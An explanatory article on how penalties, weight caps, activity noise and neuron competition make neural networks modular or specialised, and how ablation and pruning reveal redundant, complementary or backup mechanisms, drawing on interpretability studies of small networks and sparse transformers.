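# Modularity and sparse connectivity in neural networks, and the redundancy of what they learn

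## What do modular, sparse and redundant mean in a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, which a computer tunes on examples until the outputs are close to the right answers. A network is modular to the degree that it divides into parts, sparse when most of its connections or most of its activity is zero, and redundant when more than one part can do the same job. These properties are related because a network trained on a single task often learns several ways of solving it. Those ways may use separate parts of the network or share neurons, which affects whether someone can remove one without breaking the others.

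### Neurons, weights and training

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function to produce its activation. Each weight is the strength of one connection, so a weight of zero is equivalent to no connection. Neurons are arranged in layers. Bullinaria's *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems* describes a standard small network in which an input layer holds the data (such as the pixels of a tiny image), a hidden layer transforms them and an output layer gives the answer. Large language models have many more layers and other components, such as attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another.

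Training usually means gradient descent. The network starts with random weights and processes some examples, and an error measure, also called the loss, puts a single number on how far its outputs lie from the right answers. Calculus gives the slope of the loss E with respect to each weight w, and the training program moves every weight a small step downhill:

new w = w − η · ∂E/∂w

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step many times. The final weights determine the rule that the network follows, which nobody writes down.

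A classifier's last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. If a network that classifies dogs as either beagles or pugs gives "beagle" a logit of 2 and "pug" a logit of 0, the probability of "beagle" is e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%. Several parts of a network can add to the same logit, so the amount a part adds is a useful measure of its contribution.

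In ablation, researchers disable part of a network and see what changes, to learn what depends on that part. The crudest way is to set the part's activations to zero, and adding random noise to them does much the same. But zero can be an abnormal value for a neuron that is usually active, and then some of the damage comes from the abnormal value rather than from losing the part. Mean ablation reduces this problem by freezing each neuron at its average activation.

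At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used mean ablation to isolate circuits in small language models trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). A circuit is the set of neurons and weights that carries out one rule or behaviour. One of the circuits they isolated has nine connections and closes strings with the matching quotation mark. An early neuron responds to any opening quote, a second neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, and a later attention head copies the second neuron's signal to the point where the string has to end.

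Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits were sufficient and necessary for a task. When they froze everything outside a circuit, the model could still do the task, so the circuit was sufficient. When they ablated only the circuit, performance fell severely, so it was also necessary. A complete redundant circuit elsewhere in the model would have made this drop smaller, unless it relied on some of the same neurons.

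### Separate wiring and separate work

"Module" has two meanings, and writers switch between them. In the structural sense, a module is a group of neurons with many connections inside the group and few to the outside. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) takes this definition from graph theory. A common measure of structural modularity, Q, is the share of connections that fall within groups minus the share expected if the same connections were placed at random. In a network with two equal groups, half of the connections would fall within groups by chance, so if 90% do, Q is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The maximum Q for two equal groups is 0.5.

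In the functional sense, neurons are specialised when one group handles one sub-task or cue and another group handles a different one. Béna and Goodman (2021) point out in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* that structure is easy to measure by counting connections, but function is harder to measure because it requires deciding what counts as a sub-network doing its job independently.

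Structural separation and specialisation do not imply each other. A network could have two separate halves that both respond to a dog's snout, while another could have distinct snout and ear neurons scattered throughout a densely connected network. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) warns that architectural separation does not guarantee meaningful roles. It also reports that groups of neurons that compete during training come to specialise even when the network is dense.

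### Sparse weights and sparse activity

"Sparse" also has two meanings. A network has sparse weights, or sparse connectivity, when most of the possible connections between its neurons are zero or absent. It has sparse activity when only a small fraction of its neurons are active at any one time (Bricken, 2025, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*). The connections stay the same from one input to the next, but the set of active neurons changes, and even a densely connected network can have sparse activity.

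In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, about one weight in 1,000 and one activation in four were nonzero. People often call mixture-of-experts language models sparse because these models send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks, but Gao and colleagues class them as dense because almost all of their weights are nonzero.

Sparse weights make mechanisms easier to find. As *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes, a zero weight contributes nothing, so only the few nonzero weights need explaining. But sparsity alone does not make a network modular. Deleting 999 of every 1,000 connections could leave the rest spread evenly across the network, with no groups.

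### One set of pictures, two rules

Suppose a network learns to name a dog's breed from photographs, nearly all of which show both the snout and the ears. A rule that uses only the snout may fit all the training pictures, and so may a rule that uses only the ears, or one that combines the two. These rules agree on every training picture, so the training data alone do not determine which one the network learns. But they give different answers on new pictures such as a dog with its ears under a hat, or a crossbreed with a pug's snout and a beagle's ears. How the network generalises, meaning how it answers on new pictures, therefore depends on which rule it has learned.

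*Decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks* gives the example of breed classifiers, which in practice develop both a snout detector and an ear detector. If both were perfect, the network would need only one of them, and they would be fully redundant. In actual networks, each detector provides partial, overlapping evidence, so the network does better with both. The hope behind the essay is that the two rules sit in parts of the network separate enough for someone to disable an unwanted rule and keep the wanted one. Whether this is possible depends a good deal on how the two mechanisms relate.

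### How two mechanisms can relate

The snout mechanism and the ear mechanism are *redundant* if each is enough for the task without the other. They are *complementary* if each carries part of the evidence and the network needs both to reach the right answer. The ear mechanism is a *backup* if it contributes little while the snout mechanism works, but takes over some of the work when the snout mechanism fails. They are *independent* if either can change or disappear without altering how the other works.

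The table shows how each case might look in an ablation experiment. The accuracies are invented and assume a choice among ten breeds, so guessing gives 10%.

| Relation between A and B | Both present | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 95% | 94% | 94% | 10% |
| Complementary | 95% | 45% | 50% | 10% |
| B is a backup for A | 95% | 85% | 95% | 10% |
| Independent (tested on pictures with the snout hidden) | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |

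In the redundant row, removing only A lowers accuracy by a single point, so an experimenter might conclude that A does nothing, and the same is true of B. Only the last column shows that the network needs at least one of them, so a test for redundancy has to include removing both.

Complementary mechanisms are easier to spot, since removing either one lowers accuracy. Real pairs often fall between the first two rows. For example, accuracies of 80% and 75% after single removals would suggest partial redundancy. The result can also depend on the test pictures, since two detectors that duplicate each other on sharp photographs may both be necessary on blurred ones.

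Accuracy alone cannot show whether B is a backup, because the numbers in the third row would be the same if B had been working at full strength from the start and were a slightly worse detector than A. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring B directly. B is a backup if it adds 0.2 to the correct breed's logit while A is running and 3 once A is gone, but an ordinary redundant mechanism if it adds 3 in both conditions.

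Independence is a different kind of property from the other three, so its row uses special pictures. When the snout is hidden, only the ears can help, and removing A doesn't change B's performance. Likewise, removing B when the ears are hidden should not change A's performance. Redundant mechanisms can pass both tests, and so can complementary ones if each uses its own cue and the network only adds their scores. A backup cannot be independent of the mechanism it backs up, because its behaviour changes when that mechanism is removed.

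### The first modular networks

Early work on modular networks was inspired by the brain. The primate visual system identifies objects along one pathway and processes their location along another. Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Why are "What" and "Where" Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, built small networks to see what advantages such a division might have. Each input image showed one of nine shapes in one of nine positions on a simulated retina of 5 × 5 points, giving 81 images in all. The network had to report both the shape and the position. In one design, each of the 18 hidden neurons fed both the shape and position outputs, while in the others each fed only one of the two.

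In *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks*, Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi (2000) report that the best split gave 14 hidden neurons to "what", the harder task, and 4 to "where". They describe the modular networks as learning much better than the others. In their own summary, Rueckl and colleagues were more cautious, saying that splitting helped only under some circumstances and that both streams needed enough neurons.

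Di Ferdinando and colleagues also give a clear account of why splitting might help at all. Consider a weight that runs from the image into a hidden neuron serving both tasks. The slope that training follows is a sum of two terms:

∂E/∂w = ∂E(what)/∂w + ∂E(where)/∂w

If raising a shared weight would improve "what" but worsen "where", the two tasks' terms have opposite signs, and the step is a compromise that may suit neither task. This is called interference, or cross-talk in earlier work. In a split network each such weight affects only one task, so one of the terms is always zero and the conflict cannot arise. This argument applies to tasks with different answers. A snout rule and an ear rule are both meant to produce the same breed name, so they are less likely to push a shared weight in opposite directions, and interference gives a weaker reason to expect them to separate.

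In the 1989 networks, the researchers chose the division by hand. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, published in 1991 by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, described a way for the system to learn the division during training. Jacobs and Geoffrey Hinton had first presented the idea at a summer school in 1988. Several small "expert" networks receive the same input, and a gating network decides how much each expert should count for that input. When the answer is wrong, training mainly changes the experts that the gating network gave the most weight.

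Earlier versions scored the experts by comparing the right answer with a blend of all their outputs, so each expert learned to correct the error the others had left, and a change in one shifted the target for the rest. Jacobs and colleagues instead required each expert to produce the whole answer. In the terms of the table, the old score pushed the experts towards being complementary on every case. The new score favoured experts that were each sufficient on their own cases, though not redundant, since another expert might be useless on those cases.

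They tested the system on four spoken vowels, training it on 50 speakers and testing it on 25 others. With four experts, it reached the target error after an average of 1,124 passes through the data, while an ordinary network of roughly the same size took 2,209. Both were 90% accurate on the test speakers, so the only gain was in training speed. The gate ended up using only two or three experts, whether it had four or eight.

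Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, then gave the "what" and "where" tasks to three experts of different sizes. In every run, the simplest expert, which had no hidden layer, learned "where", and one of the two larger experts learned "what". This allocation is sensible because a network without a hidden layer can learn "where". The gate received a label identifying the current task, so it did not have to learn that there were two.

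Later simulations weakened the case for modules as a general remedy. Bullinaria bred populations of 100 networks on the same "what" and "where" images, selecting those that learned fastest and letting the number of shared hidden neurons evolve. Fully modular networks emerged with the squared-error measure used in the 1989 study. With cross-entropy, a measure based on the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, the networks that evolved shared every hidden neuron between the tasks and learned faster than the modular ones. Bullinaria traces the difference to a known flaw in squared error, whose slope is close to zero when an output is badly wrong, so mistakes caused by interference are slow to correct. On this account, much of the early advantage of modules came from making up for a poor choice of error measure.

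The choice of tasks also mattered. One pair of simple classification tasks favoured modules even with all connections allowed, and Bullinaria found no general rule for predicting which pairs would. Limiting the connections, however, favoured modules for every pair he tried. As he reduced the share of connections allowed between layers, the number of hidden neurons shared by the "what" and "where" tasks fell almost linearly, and it stayed close to zero once fewer than half of the connections remained.

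## How does penalising connections split a network into modules?

Bullinaria's networks became more modular when he allowed fewer connections between layers. A penalty on connections can have a similar effect during ordinary gradient descent. It adds a term to the loss for every connection, so training keeps a connection only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds. Whether modules form depends on the type of penalty, and the most common type does not produce them.

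### Why ordinary training mixes signals

Swapping two neurons in the same layer of a trained network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes, so its loss stays the same. The usual penalties on weights also stay the same, because they depend only on how large the weights are. *Seeing Is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) suggests that this is why artificial networks are less modular than brains. In a brain, a long connection uses energy and space and delays the signal, so the brain benefits from keeping neurons that work together close to each other. Neurons in an artificial layer have no distances between them, so grouping them has no such benefit.

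This can only be part of the explanation. Reordering the neurons in a layer does not destroy modules, because a group of neurons with many connections between them is still a group when its members are scattered along the layer. The larger problem is that a modular solution has no advantage over a mixed one. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) point out in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* that there are many more ways to solve a task by mixing the inputs in the early layers and separating them later than by keeping them apart throughout.

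In a small example, two neurons must pass on two signals, x₁ and x₂, without distortion. Each signal can have its own neuron, which takes two weights of 1. Alternatively, one neuron can hold (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and the other (x₁ − x₂)/√2, from which the next layer can recover both signals. This takes four weights with absolute values of about 0.71. The most common penalty, L2, is the sum of the squared weights. It is 2 for both arrangements, so it does not discourage mixing. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values, does discourage mixing, because it is 2 for the separate arrangement and 2.83 for the mixed one.

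L1 also removes many connections altogether by reducing their weights to zero. It pushes a weight toward zero equally hard however small the weight becomes. The push from L2 fades as the weight approaches zero, so L2 tends to leave many small weights.

### Giving each connection a length

Brain-Inspired Modular Training, the method Liu and colleagues propose, starts from L1 and penalises long connections more than short ones. It has three steps.

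The first step is to give every neuron a position. In the simplest version, the network lies on a flat sheet, with each layer's neurons evenly spaced along a line and the layers stacked one above another. The length d of a connection is the sideways distance between its two neurons plus the gap between their layers.

The second step adds the cost of the connections to the loss:

ℓ = ℓ_pred + λ (Σ d·|w| + Σ y·|b|)

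Here ℓ_pred is the ordinary prediction error, w is a weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The last term covers the biases, b, the constants that neurons add to their sums, and y is the gap between layers. If every layer had zero width, all connections would have the same length and the formula would reduce to plain L1. In several of the experiments, the layers were 2 units wide and 0.1 apart. A connection to the neuron directly above then had a length of 0.1, while one from one end of a layer to the opposite end of the next had a length of about 2.1, so the penalty on the same weight was about 21 times as large. A connection survives only if strengthening it would reduce the prediction error faster than it increases the penalty, so a long connection has to reduce the error much faster than a short one.

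The third step swaps neurons, because gradient descent can get stuck. Suppose a neuron on the far right of a layer connects mainly to neurons on the left, so its connections are long. Gradient descent cannot move the neuron. It could only weaken the neuron's connections while building up a replacement on the left, and the prediction error might rise along the way. Swapping the neuron and its weights with one on the left shortens the connections without changing the network's outputs. Trying every possible order would take too long, so every 200 training steps the program considers only the neurons with the largest total weights, and for each one makes the swap that shortens its connections most.

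The clearest demonstration used a pair of formulas with no inputs in common:

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄)
y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

The network received all four inputs and had to produce both outputs, and nothing in its design indicated which inputs belonged together. After training it had two parallel modules, one connecting x₂ and x₄ to y₁ and the other connecting x₁ and x₃ to y₂.

Other formulas gave different structures. When the targets were x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², the network computed each square once and shared it among the outputs, using only three active neurons in one layer. When the target was the distance between two points, which is the square root of a sum of squares, a single neuron in a late layer had a value close to that sum. Penalising connections therefore separates only the computations that have nothing to share, and lets the others share their intermediate results.

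### What length and swapping add to sparsity

Liu and colleagues tested combinations of an L1 penalty, connection length and swaps on a problem with outputs x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. L1 alone gave a sparse network without visible modules. Adding either length or swaps made the network easier to read, and adding both gave two parallel modules. The network trained with all three had slightly higher test error than one trained without any penalty, but lower test error than the one trained with L1 alone.

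That comparison relied on looking at diagrams. The journal version of *Seeing Is Believing* (2023) also calculates the modularity score Q, averaged over five random starts. In the table, the "permutations" task is to combine two reorderings of four objects. In the "line" task, a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) must infer the slope of a line from one example. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits.

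| Task | Q, no penalty | Q, L1 only | Q, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate formulas | 0.207 | 0.512 | 0.581 |
| Permutations | 0.129 | 0.371 | 0.634 |
| Line | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.161 |
| MNIST digits | 0.073 | 0.099 | 0.238 |

On the two separate formulas, L1 accounts for most of the increase, so the modules there come more from sparsity than from geometry. On the digits, L1 adds little, and most of the increase comes from length and swaps. The score of 0.581 is above 0.5, the maximum for two groups, so the scoring algorithm must have counted at least three groups in some of the networks, perhaps because y₁ is itself a sum of two separate parts.

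The loss in performance varied by task. Liu and colleagues first reported that accuracy on MNIST fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. In the journal version, the five-run average fell only to 98.2%, with a spread of 0.2 to 0.3 points between runs, so this small loss could partly be due to chance. Performance fell more on the distance formula, where the error rose about elevenfold from a very low starting point.

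Nainani tested the method independently in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). He trained digit classifiers in five ways and used an automatic search to find the neurons that detect closed circles, comparing images such as an 8 and a 3. The circuit left out 98.6% of the connections in the network trained with the full method, 98.2% with the length penalty but no swaps, and 95.5% with the L1 penalty alone. The full method's circuit also matched its network's logits most closely. On a second task, detecting straight lines, it matched them no better than the L1 circuit did, given the margin of error. Swapping raised memory use during training by about half and made training much slower. The length penalty alone gave most of the benefit for finding circuits, while using less memory and training time.

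All these networks are small, and their wiring depends on chance. Liu and colleagues trained one on modular addition (clock arithmetic), and it formed three modules that vote on the answer. When the researchers added noise of about one part in a million to its starting weights, the modules stayed mostly in the same places, but many connections near the output changed.

### Why the penalty works against redundancy

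An L1 penalty on connection weights discourages redundant mechanisms. Suppose an output must receive a signal at a strength of 4 through a chain of two connections whose weights multiply. A single chain can use weights of 2 and 2, for an L1 penalty of 4. Two identical chains that each supply half the signal need four weights of about 1.41, for a penalty of about 5.66. L1 therefore favours merging the duplicates. The L2 penalty is 8 for either arrangement, so it doesn't favour merging them.

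Liu and colleagues saw this kind of trimming in a classifier they trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Midway through training, the hidden neurons connected to both class outputs, but by the end they connected to only one. The other output's connections were redundant because softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits. Six useful hidden neurons remained, and removing any one of the surviving weights caused mistakes.

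For the dog classifier, this suggests that a strong penalty would keep both the snout detector and the ear detector only if each improved accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty on its own connections. The mechanisms that remain after such training are therefore more likely to be complementary than fully redundant, so a modular network trained this way is a poor guide to how much redundancy ordinary training produces.

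### Capping the number of weights

Gao and colleagues set the number of connections in advance instead of penalising them. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights allowed over the first half of training. They also tried penalising the number of nonzero weights, which gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity.

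The effect was measured on 20 small tasks about Python code, each with two possible answers. For each task, a search using mean ablation looked for the smallest circuit that could still reach a target loss. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes, each a single neuron or a single channel that carries a number. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so someone might be able to trace the circuit from the wiring without first knowing the task.

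Two small circuits can share neurons, so a circuit can be small without being separate. Gao and colleagues report that concepts in the more complex circuits are often still spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though less so than in dense models.

They also worked out a circuit that determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head in layer 2 averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. They predicted from this circuit that a long list should dilute the average and cause a mistake. The full model did make this mistake, which is good evidence that the circuit reflects what the model does. Dense models of similar ability made it too.

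The bracket circuit also contained duplication, despite the severe limit on weights. Layer 3 wrote almost the same signal as layer 2 to the same channel. One of layer 3's heads ran essentially the same computation as layer 2, and another copied layer 2's result. Setting layer 3's contribution to zero raised the loss by 0.004 per token (a token is a short piece of text), while replacing it with a rescaled copy of layer 2's signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. To simplify the circuit, the researchers removed layer 3's part and scaled up layer 2's to compensate.

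Gao and colleagues call these nodes redundant, but they are redundant only in a loose sense. Layer 3 adds little information that layer 2 lacks, but it strengthens the signal, and the model performs worse without it. The model can do without layer 3 only if layer 2 is amplified. The same was true of a component in the circuit's final layer. An ordinary ablation would make such components look necessary, so whether two parts count as duplicates can depend on whether the experimenter allows rescaling.

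The main drawback of these sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. Graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely to ever match the efficiency of dense ones, and they had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. As a partial workaround, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other type.

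### Can pruning invent a circuit?

A search for the smallest circuit that performs a task could find one that the model does not use. Removing a node changes the input to later nodes, and the search can choose among an enormous number of combinations. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tested this with small sparse models trained on simple stories. Gao and colleagues' main result mostly held up, as the sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one. But several checks suggested that the circuits did not show how the models worked.

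One check applied pruning to a nonsense task. The real task was to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "she", or with "he" if the name was male. In the nonsense version, the correct continuation was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. We wouldn't expect a story model to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was only a little harder to fit.

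Pruning also changed what some components did. In the full model, one attention head attended to the name earlier in the sentence. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to every word, and the circuit still worked because its remaining nodes responded strongly only to names. Another node separated questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

The most telling check used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two people in the pruning examples were always of opposite gender, so a model could get the pronoun right either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and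 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 produced a circuit that used the other rule and got the same-gender sentences wrong. Pruning is therefore ambiguous in the same way as training on the dog photographs, where a snout rule and an ear rule fit equally well.

It is uncertain how much this undermines the original circuits. Drori set the removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Drori now thinks that averages might have given more faithful circuits, although these would have had around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. The original circuits also passed Gao and colleagues' test of whether a circuit is necessary. This test would detect a circuit built from irrelevant nodes, but not one whose nodes matter in the full model for a different reason. The bracket circuit has stronger support because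 it predicted new errors.

Drori's criticism applies to the pruning method, not to sparse training itself. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid pruning by testing one weight at a time in the complete model. They disabled a weight, asked a language model to describe the contexts where this changed the predictions, and tested the description on new text. They found reliable descriptions for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from the model by Gao and colleagues and 9.6% of those from one of Drori's sparse models, compared with 1.5% for Drori's dense model and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, another small dense language model. Sparse training seems to make individual weights easier to understand, though most nonzero weights still have no reliable short description.

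### Noise that grows with activity

Qian and colleagues obtained modules by adding random noise to the activation of each hidden neuron during training, without penalising connection length or limiting the number of weights. Their network had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a different random function of one input. Noise of a constant size left the inputs mixed. When the noise grew with the neuron's activation, as it does in real neurons, the network split into four modules, one for each function.

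They explain the difference by calculating how much error the noise adds. For a network with one hidden layer, the average extra squared error is

σ² Σ W²·|h|^α

where σ is the strength of the noise, h is a hidden neuron's activation, W is the weight of one of its outgoing connections, and α controls how quickly the noise grows with activity. With α = 0 the activation drops out of the formula and leaves the L2 penalty, which does not discourage mixing. With α = 1 or 2, a connection costs more when the neuron behind it is more active. This favours neurons that respond to only some of the inputs and stay quiet otherwise.

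Qian and colleagues also got modules without noise by adding the formula to the training loss as a penalty. The result depended on using neurons whose output keeps rising with their input. Modules were much weaker when the output levelled off, and multiplicative noise (α = 2) did not produce them in a purely linear network.

Qian and colleagues did not get clear modules from plain L1, which seems to conflict with the Q scores that Liu and colleagues report. Part of the disagreement may come from the measure Qian and colleagues chose, because L1 left many neurons unused and unused neurons make that measure unstable.

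The method needs a lot of data. To establish that an output ignores an input, the training examples must include points close enough together, in every direction at once, to show that changing the input makes no difference. If one input needs m examples, D inputs need roughly D × mᴰ. With m = 5, four inputs need about 2,500 examples and eight need about 3 million. Experiments with different numbers of inputs showed the same exponential growth.

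With enough data, the modular networks were more robust to noise than networks trained with L2. In a mixed network, the effects of irrelevant inputs on an output have to cancel exactly, and noise disrupts the cancellation. A modular network avoids this problem because irrelevant inputs aren't connected to the output.

### Competition between groups of neurons

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* restricts which neurons can be active for each image, rather than restricting the weights. Rossigneux and Haroun divided a layer of 512 neurons into four groups and kept only the group with the strongest activity on for each image. An added loss term rewards the network when one group is clearly the most active on each image and when the groups are selected equally often across images. This term does not use the class labels.

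On a set of photographs from 100 classes, a network with four competing groups reached 57.8% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. The groups came to specialise in related classes, such as dogs or vehicles. This specialisation can be measured by the mutual information between an image's class and the winning group, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1.39 if the class fully determines which group wins. It was 0.65 with competition and 0.04 in the ordinary network. A third network, trained with a penalty that encouraged weights to stay within preset groups, scored only 0.05. In this network, the penalty separated the groups' wiring but hardly affected which group responded to which class.

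Ablation gives weaker evidence that the groups specialise. Removing a group lowered accuracy by 22.4 percentage points on its own classes and 11.4 on the others, a gap of 11.0. Removing matching blocks of neurons from the ordinary network gave a gap of 10.6. So although the groups responded to different classes, the effects of removing them were not much more class-specific than those of removing arbitrary blocks. The evidence was stronger when the competition took place one layer later, where the gap was 18.2, against about 7 in the ordinary network.

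When the groups competed during training and only the winner was active, the winner had to be good enough by itself. In one run, turning on all four groups afterwards lowered accuracy from 58.1% to 53.5%, which suggests that the extra groups interfered with the winner. In a comparison network where all four groups stayed on during training, the groups also specialised, but the network performed badly with only the winner on, so the groups were complementary.

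### Sparsity with several tasks at once

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (*Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, 2026) applied an L1 penalty to a network that learned five rules together. The network had to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from two binary numbers, a and b, and give each result at a separate set of outputs. The researchers silenced each weight in turn and measured the change in each rule's output to find which weights mattered for that rule. They then silenced all but the most important weights for one rule.

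With a strong enough L1 penalty, the small subnetwork that remained was nearly as accurate on its own rule as the full network, and less accurate on the others. Without a penalty, the selected weights made up about a quarter of the network and preserved the rule less well. An L2 penalty again had much less effect than L1. Weights specialised mostly in the deeper layers. The third layer of weights scored 0.88 with a strong L1 penalty and 0.28 without one, on a measure that rises as each weight's influence concentrates on fewer rules. The first layer still served several rules. The penalty left these common early steps in place, as it did the shared squares in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

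The subnetworks also worked in new combinations. The researchers used the addition subnetwork to calculate a + b, rounded its output to binary digits, and passed it to the multiplication subnetwork together with a. Without retraining, the pair calculated a(a + b) at least as accurately as the full network did at the stronger penalty settings.

These subnetworks are sufficient for their rules, but the experiment cannot show that no other part of the network could carry them out. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that silencing one weight at a time may miss redundant pathways. Keeping a subnetwork and silencing everything else would not reveal a second copy either, because it would silence the copy too.

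## When does separate wiring lead to separate functions?

A penalty or a limit on connections can separate a network's wiring, but the separated parts may still do the same work. To test how closely wiring and function are linked, Béna and Goodman built networks with two halves, varied the number of connections between the halves, and measured how much each half specialised.

### Two halves and one shared bit

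Each half has 100 neurons, all connected to one another, and receives an image of its own handwritten digit. The halves are recurrent, which means that their neurons keep passing signals to each other, here for five time steps. The network has to return the first digit if the two digits are both odd or both even, and the second digit otherwise. For example, the answer is 3 for a 3 and a 7, and 8 for a 3 and an 8.

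Each half can recognise its own digit and needs only one bit from the other half, to tell it whether the other digit is odd or even. But the halves can exchange more than one bit. Identifying one of ten digits takes only about 3.3 bits, so a channel slightly wider than the task requires would let each half identify the other's digit, and nothing in the training discourages that.

The number of cross-connections ranged from one in each direction to all 10,000 possible, and p is the fraction present. Whenever a cross-connection's weight fell to zero during training, the program replaced it with another chosen at random, so even a very small number of cross-connections could end up in useful places. Each half produced its own answer, and the network used the one with the higher score.

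The modularity score Q is easy to work out for this design. With N neurons in each half, there are 2N² connections inside the halves and 2pN² between them, so the share inside is 1/(1 + p). Subtracting the half expected by chance gives:

Q = 1/(1 + p) − ½ = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p)

| Fraction of cross-connections, p | Cross-connections each way | Share of all connections inside the halves | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
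| 1 | 10,000 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 67% | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 2,500 | 80% | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 91% | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99% | 0.490 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 99.99% | 0.4999 |

Even at a Q of 0.41, fairly close to the maximum of 0.5, the halves still have 1,000 connections in each direction for a task that needs one bit. Going from 100 connections to one raises Q by only 0.01, so Q barely changes over the range in which the channel becomes really narrow.

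### Three measures of specialisation

Measuring what each half does is harder. Neither half was trained to identify a digit by itself, so testing it on that task requires some retraining, which can change what the half does. Béna and Goodman therefore used three measures with different weaknesses.

*Bottleneck retraining* measures how well each digit can be read from a half's output. The researchers put a layer of five neurons between each half and its answer, trained the network on the main task and froze it. They then retrained only the final connections to name one of the two digits. A specialised half should do well on its own digit and badly on the other. The narrow layer is necessary because 100 neurons hold so much of the original image that a retrained output can recognise digits even when the half's recurrent weights are random.

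*Weight masks* locate the weights that matter for each digit. A search finds the 5% of weights that best recognise one digit when all other weights are set to zero, and the measure is the share of those weights in each half. Like the pruning that Drori criticised, this search can find a working subnetwork even in an untrained network. Béna and Goodman checked that the masks performed substantially better in trained networks.

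*Correlation* needs no retraining. The researchers held one digit fixed, varied the other, and compared a half's activity across the images. A half is specialised if its activity hardly changes when the other half's digit changes.

Each measure gives each half one number for its own digit and one for the other. The specialisation score is their difference divided by their sum. A half that could identify its own digit 90% of the time and the other digit 30% of the time would score (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5.

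On the bottleneck and correlation measures, specialisation began to rise only when p fell below 0.01, equivalent to a Q above 0.49 and fewer than 100 connections in each direction. The weight-mask score rose from the start, but stayed low until p had fallen to about 0.11 and Q had risen to about 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, with about 18% of the cross-connections present, the halves showed little or no specialisation on any measure.

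### Correlated inputs and scarce resources

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) repeated the experiment with 25 neurons in each half and replaced the weight masks with an ablation test. They trained a new output to identify both digits from the activity of both halves, silenced one half, and checked which digit the output could no longer identify. Specialisation was still weak at Q values above 0.4 and rose sharply only when Q was near its maximum.

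They also varied the relation between the two digits. When the digits were often the same, the halves did not specialise, because knowing one digit gave a good idea of the other. Specialisation was stronger when the halves received letters from two separate sets, so that learning to read one set helped less with the other. This is discouraging for the dog classifier, because snout and ears nearly always indicate the same breed. Even a network with separate wiring for them might mix the two cues.

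Limiting the number of cross-connections or neurons encouraged the halves to specialise, but which limit mattered most depended on the inputs. When each half received only its own image, the number of cross-connections mattered most, because information about the other digit could reach it only through them. When both halves received both images, the number of neurons mattered most, and the halves specialised once they were too small to recognise two digits each.

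Halves also specialised less when they competed to give the answer than when they fed a shared output. In the competing networks, one half often ended up making all the decisions, so it needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that one half deciding while the other supplies context is also a division of labour, though their measures do not detect it. The 100-neuron networks had competing outputs, so the 1% threshold partly reflects that design and is unlikely to be a general constant.

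*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* starts from the similar observation that a designer can guarantee that modules will combine, but not that each will specialise. It studies this problem mathematically, using modules made of linear neurons.

### When sharing neurons is more efficient

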